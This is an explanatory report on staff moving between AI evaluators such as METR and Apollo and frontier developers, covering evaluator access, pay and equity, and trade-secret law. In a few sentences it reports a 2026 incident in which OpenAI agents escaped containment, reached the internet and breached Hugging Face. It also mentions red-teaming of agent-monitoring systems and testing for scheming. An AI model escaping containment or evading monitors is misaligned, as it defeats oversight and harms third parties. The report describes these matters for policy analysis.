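# Staff moves between AI evaluators and frontier AI developers, and the risk to trade secrets

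## Who examines frontier AI models, and what they are allowed to see

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make these models. These *developers*, or labs, have always tested their own models, and since about 2023 they have let small outside organisations, the *evaluators*, test them too. Developers want to hire evaluator staff because they know how to find out what a model can do and how it goes wrong. People therefore move from evaluators to developers and sometimes back again, a pattern known in other industries as the revolving door.

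Staff moves between evaluators and developers raise two concerns. Someone who has read one developer's confidential records may join a rival and disclose or use them. Some of those records will be *trade secrets*, meaning information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may also go easy on it, a risk that exists even if nobody leaks anything. Both concerns depend on what evaluators get to see, which until recently was fairly little.

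### The evaluators and who pays them

The best known of them is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donors supply nearly all its money, and it has a small contract from the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it examines.

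Apollo Research became known for testing for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its overseers did not intend. Philanthropists funded its early years, including through a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits while holding to a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It gave growing market demand as a reason and set up a team to build products that monitor AI agents. Transluce has stayed a nonprofit and raises donations. It builds automated tools that developers and governments use to test and monitor models. Venture investors fund Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.

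SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, checks developers' claims about the risk that their models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, tests safeguards and examines whether models behave as intended. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, although Anthropic says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. METR and the other nonprofits in talks with Anthropic planned to use their own funds.

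Two governments run taxpayer-funded evaluators. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which is also one of METR's funders. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Tests, reviews and audits

Journalists and officials use "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably, which hides large differences in how much an outsider learns.

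In a *model test*, researchers put questions or staged scenarios to a model and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the method and its weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. A tester can do the job knowing almost nothing about how the company built the model.

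A *review* starts from a document the developer has written. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its reasoning about the dangers of its models, and METR's staff check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. For the pilot report of summer 2025, METR drew on unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer mostly reads and asks questions, and need not run new experiments. Much of what the reviewer reads is confidential.

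An *audit* also measures a developer against a standard, and it covers the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper defines four assurance levels. At the lowest, which it regards as the peak of practice at the time of writing, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, but the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

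METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as an attempt to "pilot some informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and said the field still needed evaluators with formal arrangements and firm commitments on access.

### The ladder of access

How much an evaluator can learn depends on what the developer grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. With *grey-box* access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal numbers, and with *white-box* access, the evaluator sees all of them and can train the model further. Combining model access with information gives a rough scale of how much an evaluator can see.

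| What the developer opens | What evaluator staff see | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Outputs of a released model, safeguards on | Nothing a paying customer could not |
| Unreleased model | Outputs before launch, sometimes with refusals switched off; sometimes the model's reasoning transcripts | What is coming and how strong it is; where the safeguards are weak |
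| Some internals | The odds the model assigns to each possible next word; some activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| All internals | Every activation, plus the ability to retrain the model | Much of the model's design; in the worst case the model itself |
| Records, code and people | Training data and methods, use of computing power, internal test results, interviews with staff | How the company builds its models |

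Reasoning transcripts, also called chains of thought, are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to.

Evaluators first see commercially valuable information when they get access to an unreleased model, but most of it, such as what the developer is about to launch, loses its value once the model is public. Knowledge of how to get round a safeguard can last longer, though it is more useful to an attacker than to a rival. Charnock and colleagues accordingly treat black-box access before launch as compatible with strong security. Grey-box access is the first level to expose secrets that stay valuable after launch. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can use them to infer internal details such as its size and architecture.

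The most valuable information is in a developer's records and in what its staff know, and an evaluator can get it without first gaining deeper access to the model. METR's reviewers could read internal documents and question engineers without having the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. Auditors need much of this information. Brundage and colleagues want them to have access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more access when the audit is meant to give more assurance. A serious audit has to include some trade secrets, though the auditor need not see all of them.

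### How access deepened

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. The team did not have the final version of GPT-4 and had not done its own fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). It said it needed both to judge the launched model reliably. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had submitted its models to independent evaluators (Amodei, 2023), at a time when independent evaluation consisted of pilots like these.

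Government institutes were the next to examine models. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024. That August, the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Testing periods remained short. In 2025, Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

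From late 2025, evaluators shifted from studying models to studying the companies that develop them. According to its own list of work, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025 and carried out four more reviews of the company's reports between March and November 2026. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood repeated the exercise at OpenAI in October. Between the two exercises, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access for that report to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public facts such as how the companies used those models internally.

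In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a task, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help write the account of the incident. Apollo Research saw the incident as settling an old argument about testing. In its view, the problem arose well before the model was finished, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it, and only evaluators with the same access as employees could have.

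Dario Amodei cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. In it he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the completed model. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) summarised the offer as desks, badges, company computers and the freedom to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026).

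Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, in which a regulator's examiners work alongside the bank's own employees. The comparison fits the evaluators' working arrangements better than their authority, because bank examiners have legal powers from the state, while the embedded evaluators of 2026 were chosen and invited by the developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The companies promised technical controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is not legally binding. It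 also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can honour it with anything from a narrow model test to something close to a full audit.

Six METR employees had started work inside Anthropic by 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In early December the six signatories of the accord agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Amodei said in November that he wants embedded evaluators written into law.

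### Small evaluators, large developers

Very few people are available to meet this demand. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time employees that autumn, by CNBC's count, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Its website lists 25 people as technical staff, so the six inside Anthropic are a large share of its technical capacity.

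The rest of the field is smaller or newer. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. AVERI, an institute that promotes audits, started with $7.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, had led policy research at OpenAI for seven years. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards (the documents that developers publish with a new model) and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations were the developers' own. The rest came from a small group of organisations that appear repeatedly across developers, and some of them receive funding from the companies they help to evaluate.

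Because of that repetition, deeper access makes staff moves matter more. In 2023, a tester who left for a rival took along some impressions of a model that the public would soon be using. An evaluator who has spent months inside a developer knows how it trains and monitors its models, and the evaluator's colleagues may know the same about a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who serve several developers could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge between them, although they think leaks are unlikely and the risk is manageable. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic kept its models' architecture off limits even to the embedded team because evaluators may also work for other companies.

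Knowledge can spread in that way without anyone changing jobs, but a job change makes it much more likely that someone will use it. Evaluators recruit from the same pool as developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that to judge developers' increasingly complex safety arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, and compete directly with the labs for them.

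## Who moves between evaluators and developers, and why

Evaluators compete with developers for recruits and also lose staff to them, and a few researchers have moved in both directions. Individual moves are easy to find because people list their former employers on their profiles. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many staff leave evaluators each year or where they go.

### What counts as a revolving door

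A *revolving door* is the repeated movement of people, in either direction, between the bodies that examine an industry and the firms they examine. A familiar example is finance, where people move between regulators and banks. In frontier AI, the examining bodies are private and government evaluators, and the firms are the developers.

In a revolving door, one organisation has to examine the other, so a researcher's move from Google DeepMind to Meta doesn't count. The movement also has to recur, so a single hire is not enough, though ten might be. Nobody has to make a round trip, as long as some people leave evaluators for developers while others move the other way. Movers also need not have tested their new employer's models themselves. That detail matters a great deal for trade secrets, however, because someone who never opened a developer's records has nothing from them to disclose.

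*Brain drain* happens when people leave a sector and too few arrive to replace them. The journalist Celia Ford compared it with the revolving door in June 2026, in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. Ford named three economists, Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who had recently left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and two philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, who had gone to DeepMind. Universities do not inspect developers, so these departures are brain drain. Ford worried that they could still start to work like a revolving door if the people best placed to keep AI companies honest join those companies or think they have a good chance of doing so. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, became OpenAI's head of strategic futures in June 2026. His move is closer to the strict definition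 of a revolving door, since the White House makes policy for the industry.

*Poaching* means that an employer actively recruits another organisation's staff, and it can happen between any two organisations. When OpenAI hired the safety specialist Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* treated the hire as a sign of growing competition for talent among leading developers. That was poaching but not a revolving-door move, because neither company examines the other. An evaluator's employee who answers a developer's public job advert makes a revolving-door move without being poached.

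A developer could also buy a whole evaluation company, including its employees, files and contracts. The developer might then get confidential material belonging to the evaluator's other clients, who may be its competitors, unless their agreements prevented it. No developer appears to have bought any of the evaluators that test frontier models. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who could sell. Apollo Research and Goodfire have shareholders, so buying them is at least possible.

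Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), is the hardest case to classify using these distinctions. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Mechanize's stated aim is to automate work across the economy. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director since its launch.

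Neither organization in that move fits the definition cleanly. Epoch tests and compares models, but it does not inspect developers' private records as METR now does. Mechanize does not build frontier models, though it supplies companies that do. Some people in the AI safety community nonetheless reacted as if an auditor had joined a client. They argued that forecasting and evaluation groups rely on others talking to them freely, and that this will stop if researchers use what they hear to speed up AI development. Defenders answered that a group that hired only committed safety advocates would become an intellectual bubble. They also asked what information anyone had misused. Critics replied that the founders were recklessly accelerating AI, an objection to the new company's purpose that would apply even if the founders had never learned anything in confidence.

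That argument involved two rules. One forbids disclosing particular information, as a doctor may not disclose a patient's records. People can understand such a rule and courts can enforce it. The other would forbid using anything learned from an organisation against its interests. Applied consistently, it would also have silenced the safety researchers who left OpenAI and criticised it, since what they knew of the company came from working there.

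Under the strict definition, the founding of Mechanize was brain drain from Epoch, a measuring organisation, and was unusual mainly because three people left together. It would count as a revolving-door case if Epoch's staff regularly saw developers' private records and regularly went on to work for developers or their suppliers.

### The moves on record

Tomek Korbak moved from a frontier developer to a government evaluator, and then to a rival developer. In *Tomek Korbak*, his mentor profile for the MATS research fellowship, he lists earlier work at Anthropic on training models to be honest, a period at Britain's AI Security Institute, and a current job at OpenAI monitoring AI agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends. At the institute he worked on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and on safety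 cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Ollie Matthews also moved from the institute to OpenAI. According to MATS, he was on the institute's control team and is now on OpenAI's alignment team, with an interest in control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Both men kept working on much the same subject after they changed employers. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, lists Apollo among his past employers but does not name his current one on his website.

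METR's departures are harder to follow. It keeps web pages for people who have left, including *Josh Clymer*, who studied how AI might cause a catastrophe, *Daniel Filan*, who assessed risks, and *Michael Chen*, who worked on policy. Each page notes that the person is no longer affiliated with METR, but none gives a destination. MATS's *Joshua Clymer* lists him as a researcher at Redwood, another nonprofit, which suggests that he, at least, did not go straight to a developer.

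Moves from developers to evaluators began with the evaluators' founders. Before she started METR, Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI she helped set safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, which was similar to the work METR later did from outside (METR, *Beth Barnes*). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously led OpenAI's Reflection Team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team (LawZero, *Geoffrey Irving*). The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led governance work at OpenAI. In 2022 and 2023 hardly anyone outside the developers had worked with a frontier model, so the new evaluators could find few leaders elsewhere.

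More recently, in 2026, METR hired Joe Benton, who had done alignment research at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who came from Google DeepMind. Both had a choice of well-funded employers, as developers were recruiting heavily at the time.

Paul Christiano has held several of these positions at once. He worked on safety at OpenAI from January 2017 to January 2021 and then set up the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. His personal page, *AI alignment*, also lists posts as an adviser to the British institute and as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on that company's board. He later evaluated frontier models for the American government's institute, now CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He remains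 a senior technical adviser at CAISI.

Christiano can hold both roles only because he will recuse himself, in his government post, from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other developers. This deals with the conflict openly, but it leaves CAISI with an adviser who cannot advise on its central task.

These cases all involve people who are prominent or who publish their careers, so they are a poor sample. They show that staff move in both directions between evaluators and developers, but not how often. The nearest thing to a census is Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), which lists 33 direct moves by 31 researchers between January 2025 and 27 August 2026. It includes only publicly reported moves and only five employers, all of them developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab). Someone could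 compile a similar list for evaluators, but it would miss junior staff, whose moves seldom make the news and who may have read as many confidential documents as their managers.

### Where the trainees go

Many evaluator staff come through short research fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, pairs each fellow with a mentor for a research project. One mentor, Korbak, wants projects to end with a paper submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run it, says its programmes have supported 446 researchers.

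That total includes everyone, whatever they did next. There appear to be no reliable public figures on what share of fellows from MATS or similar programs join developers and what share join evaluators. Individual histories suggest that a simple survey of first jobs would mislead. Balesni was a MATS fellow under the researcher Owain Evans and went on to help found Apollo. Asa Cooper Stickland, as he recounts in MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, also did the fellowship with Evans, then joined the British institute and later became a mentor himself. A survey taken a year after the fellowship would count someone who had joined an evaluator as a success for independent evaluation, even if that person later moved to a developer.

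The fellowship also introduces trainees to both evaluators and developers before they choose where to work. Its mentors include staff of OpenAI, METR, Redwood and the British institute. Fellows in Korbak and Matthews's group do research under people who work at a possible future employer.

In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, Lermen suspects that some people apply to MATS because they have heard it looks good on a CV for a doctorate or a well-paid job at a lab. He proposes that the programme state its purpose bluntly and test applicants on basic alignment questions, without internet access or AI help, partly to put such people off. This is one critic's impression, and he offers no numbers. Even if he is right about motives, the test would be a weak filter, because candidates who want a developer job have good reason to learn the answers, and many of those jobs are in safety teams that would want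 the same knowledge.

### Salary is a smaller gap than equity

METR seems mostly able to match developers' salaries, though outsiders tend to assume that evaluators cannot. Its March 2026 listing, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), offered between $285,548 and $503,116. Another listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000 in base pay, and METR was open to paying "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more. METR's recruitment page, *Careers*, describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

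Comparable figures for developers are scarce. Ford reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics, which ranges from $80,000 to $124,000. That implies a salary of roughly $240,000 to $370,000. METR's bands overlap with that range, but an entry-level economist is only a loose comparison for an experienced machine-learning researcher, whom developers may pay much more.

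Government evaluators are in a weaker position on pay. The general American federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, although agencies can pay some specialists more through special routes. Britain's institute adds an allowance to civil-service pay for its technical staff. Korbak and Matthews both left that institute for OpenAI, which is consistent with pay being a factor, but two cases are too few to show that it was.

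The private evaluators fall behind developers on equity. Developers give staff shares, which are often a large part of their pay. METR matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to give. If a developer's value multiplies, so does the value of its employees' shares, whereas a METR salary stays the same whatever happens to the industry. People who accept equity often want the money for more than a comfortable life. Some want to give it away or pay for their own research later.

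Equity also makes it expensive to leave. Shares usually *vest*, meaning that employees own them only after staying for a set time. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over fears about the safety of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested, he told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value. Most people in his place would wait the two months. Any developer employee who thinks of joining an evaluator faces the same choice each time more shares are due to vest. Someone who waits and then joins METR may still hold stock in a company that METR examines.

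### Access, computing power and influence

Ford thought access might tempt experts even more than money. Ball joined OpenAI believing that outsiders cannot see the newest work, and that decisions made inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. Evaluators feel the pull of access more strongly than professors do, because studying unreleased models is their whole job. For most of the field's history, they had access to such models for only days or weeks at a time.

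Computing power is a separate constraint. METR accepts free model use, which The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes as computing credits in exchange for help with testing. This lets a researcher run a model as often as the budget permits, but not change how it was trained. Korbak's example projects for fellows include training agents to be more honest and training them to leave reasoning that a monitor can more easily check. Outsiders can try both on smaller models with downloadable weights. Testing either on a frontier model requires the model, permission to retrain it and a lot of hardware, and only developers have all three.

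The effect of influence on these moves is harder to judge, because it draws people in both directions. A safety researcher inside a developer can change a model before its release, while an evaluator usually learns of a problem later and has to persuade someone else to fix it. Yet METR has affected the industry more than its size would suggest. It helped propose frontier safety policies, in which a company commits to safeguards as its models grow more capable, and most major developers have since adopted one. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete on METR's chart of how long a task AI agents can complete. A METR researcher may well have more say over that chart than a researcher of the same standing has over anything at a company of thousands.

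Another plausible reason for leaving is that small organisations offer few new roles, though none of the movers named here has given this reason publicly. In May 2026 Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office and hoped to have ten or more there by the end of the year (Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026)). Even METR has fewer than 50 employees. An organisation of that size has only a few management posts, and it may not have a second team for someone who is tired of the first. Growth helps for a while, since new teams need leaders.

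### A small world with one set of skills

Evaluators and developers hire from the same social circle. METR shares a building in Berkeley with other AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, works one floor above. Fellowships and joint papers add to the overlap. A researcher can often hear about an opening from a friend, and a recruiter can ask a former colleague about a candidate. Critics of the evaluators object to the overlap because they think an evaluator should not have to justify a harsh finding to friends at the company concerned. Their opponents point out that few people outside the field understand the subject, and that financial regulators hire from finance for the same reason.

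Skills learned at an evaluator transfer well to a developer. A person who has learned to attack monitoring systems for an evaluator can test the developer's own system before an outsider attacks it, and Korbak and Matthews both do similar work at OpenAI. Evaluators also screen their recruits in ways that are useful to later employers. METR may ask candidates for a coding test, a take-home task, technical and behavioural interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. A developer that hires from METR benefits from that screening for free, and from whatever the person has learned since.

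Economists would call this general training. It raises a worker's value to many employers, so the one that provides it cannot count on keeping the return. Workers can lawfully take it to a new job, and it becomes a legal problem only where it starts to include information that a particular developer wanted to keep secret.

### Reasons to stay, and to come back

Megan Kinniment, a researcher at METR, gives her reasons for doing this work in MATS's *Megan Kinniment*. She expects the development of AI to be a confusing time and wants to supply good evidence so that people can make sensible decisions. She also likes the work and feels lucky to spend her time understanding the models. These motives do not depend on a developer's share price, and a developer can only partly satisfy them, because it decides which findings are shared outside the company. Ford noted that people at the leading AI companies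 are surprisingly open for now, and even criticize their employers, but expected that the experts these companies hire would still be unable to discuss some subjects.

Embedded evaluation has weakened one reason to leave an evaluator for a developer, which is to gain access. An August 2026 advert, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, presents work inside the labs as part of what METR's researchers do. Someone who wants to see how a developer works can now do so while employed by METR, and in principle can see more than one, whereas a developer's employee sees only their own company. But embedding also gives evaluator staff months of daily contact with people who might like to hire them, so it could increase departures as easily as reduce them. The arrangement is too recent to tell which.

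Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If that is right, higher salary offers would attract few extra people, and the evaluators' best hope of growing is to recruit people who value independence more than equity.

### What turnover would do to a small evaluator

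Without a count of these moves, a hypothetical example gives some idea of scale. Suppose that a quarter of an evaluator's staff leave each year and that half of those who leave join developers. These rates are assumptions chosen to be easy to follow, and no evaluator has reported them. Of 100 people who start together, 75 would remain after one year, about 56 after two, and about 42 after three.

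| Years after joining | Still at the evaluator | Joined a developer | Left for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

If a share *q* of staff leaves each year and half of those who leave join developers, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *q*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and half of the rest have joined developers. The result depends heavily on the departure rate. After three years, 19% of the original staff have joined developers if 15% leave each year, and 36% have if 35% leave. This calculation leaves out replacements. At a 25% departure rate, an evaluator that keeps its staff at 40 by filling each vacancy loses ten people a year, five of them to developers. Over three years, 15 people join developers, compared with about 12 from the original 40, because some of the replacements leave too.

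Accountancy has long had a similar pattern. The large audit firms hire trainees every year and put them through professional exams, and many leave soon after they qualify, often for the finance department of an ordinary company and sometimes for one the firm audits. The firms plan for this turnover. Trainees do much of the routine checking while their pay is low, and a former employee who becomes a finance director may later be a client. The standards accountants learn are also public, and their profession's confidentiality rules still bind them after they change jobs.

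Evaluators have none of these protections. They hire experienced people at senior pay, their methods change with each generation of models, and they have no professional body. They are also very small. METR had a team of six inside Anthropic in October 2026. At the same assumed rates, each member of a team that size would have a one-in-eight chance of joining a developer within a year. If the six decide independently, the chance that at least one of them goes is 1 − 0.875<sup>6</sup>, or about 55%. Some of those moves would be to the company the team had been examining. That company would lose none of its own secrets by the hire, but another company the evaluator had examined might.

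## What a departing evaluator knows: trade secrets, other confidences and general skill

An evaluator's employee who leaves for a developer takes along everything learned in the old job, which the law divides into three kinds of knowledge. The first is trade secrets, which a developer can go to court to protect. The second is other confidential facts that a person has promised to keep secret. A developer can enforce that promise even when the facts are too minor or too short-lived to be trade secrets. The third is general skill, which workers may use for any later employer. An evaluator's employee who spends a few weeks inside a developer will usually gain knowledge of all three kinds.

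### The legal definition of a trade secret

The US federal definition of a trade secret is in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), which Congress amended through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, in any form, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Lawyers usually split the second condition into secrecy and value, so the definition has three parts when reasonable measures are included. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, lists the three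 parts separately.

*Secrecy* now depends on whether people who could profit from the information know it, whereas before the 2016 amendment it depended on whether the public did. The people who could profit from a frontier developer's information are mostly its rivals, so a training trick that every leading developer already uses is not a trade secret, however obscure it is to everyone else. Information that a competitor could easily learn by lawful means, such as reverse engineering or independent discovery, is not a trade secret either. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, jurors may find a trade secret in a novel compilation of well-known facts, which matters in a field that has published so much of its research.

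The information must have *value* because it is secret, so a fact that nobody else could profit from does not qualify. Potential value is enough, so research that has not yet led to a product can count.

*Reasonable measures* include limiting who can open a file and having people sign confidentiality agreements. They need not be perfect. Even in a criminal case, prosecutors do not have to prove that nobody ever disclosed the secret. A developer can show its secrets to an evaluator without losing trade secret protection, as long as the evaluator has promised to keep them confidential. If it let even a trusted evaluator's staff read its training records without such a promise, a court might well decide that it had stopped treating them as secret.

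The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret in the same three parts as the American definition. It treats information as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't know it and can't easily get it. Britain adopted almost the same wording in its Trade Secrets Regulations of 2018. For a fact about a frontier model, the American and European tests should usually give the same answer.

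### Confidential, but not a trade secret

A developer can ask evaluator staff to keep more than its trade secrets confidential. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A broad clause of this kind could cover the agenda of a meeting or the name of a manager who overruled a safety team. Neither would help a rival build a better model, so neither is likely to be a trade secret, but repeating either would still break the contract.

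Companies keep information private for several reasons. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, customer data and legally privileged information from the six METR staff embedded there, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data concerns other people and companies, who have their own claims to privacy. Privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers, and the company can lose that protection by showing the material to outsiders. Of the three, only the architecture is valuable chiefly because rivals lack it.

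British courts can also act against a *breach of confidence*, a legal wrong that does not depend on a written contract. The 2018 regulations let the holder of a trade secret bring such a claim where it gives wider protection. A trade secret is protected as long as it stays secret, while a contractual promise usually lasts as long as the contract provides.

### Where general skill begins

Trade-secret law does not cover a worker's general expertise. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, the skills, talents and abilities that people develop at work are not trade secrets. The European Union's directive likewise gives employers no ground for restricting employees' use of experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work.

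The English case *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1984) helps distinguish an employer's confidential information from a worker's own skill. Fowler, a poultry company's former sales manager, had set up a competing fresh chicken business, and the company wanted to stop him using what he had learned in his old job. The judge, Goulding, held that a worker may use trivial or public information at any time but may never use specific trade secrets for anyone but the employer, even after learning them by heart. He also recognised information that is confidential but, once learned, inevitably stays in the worker's head and becomes part of the worker's skill. The worker must keep this information private while employed but may use it after leaving, even to compete.

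Goulding's ruling concerned a man and his own employer. An evaluator's employee learns a developer's secrets while working for someone else, usually under a written agreement that may be stricter than the duties of an ordinary job. A court might therefore be less willing to treat what the employee learned from the developer as ordinary skill. A rough test is whether a capable person with no access to that developer could have learned the same thing from published research and ordinary practice. Knowledge that can't be explained without describing what one company did probably isn't skill.

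### Seven things an evaluator might learn

What evaluator staff learn from a developer's records and employees varies a good deal in its likely legal status.

| What the evaluator learned | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's architecture | Trade secret | Publication, or outsiders working it out |
| A reinforcement-learning recipe | Trade secret in its details | Rivals finding the same details themselves |
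| That an approach failed | Trade secret if specific | Vagueness, which turns it into general skill |
| A release date | Confidential; a trade secret briefly, if at all | The launch |
| An unpatched weakness in a safeguard | Confidential; arguably a trade secret | A fix |
| A safety incident | Confidential; some technical details may be trade secrets | A legal duty to report it, or wrongdoing |
| A better way to design tests | General skill | Copying somebody's unpublished tests |

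**Architecture.** A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, three lawyers at Fenwick, lists architectures among the secrets that typically set AI companies apart. Most language models use variations on the transformer, a published design, so a developer's version will contain many public components. The particular combination can still be secret, but only until outsiders can readily work it out. They may be able to work out part of it from a model's published test results, outputs and speed, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026).

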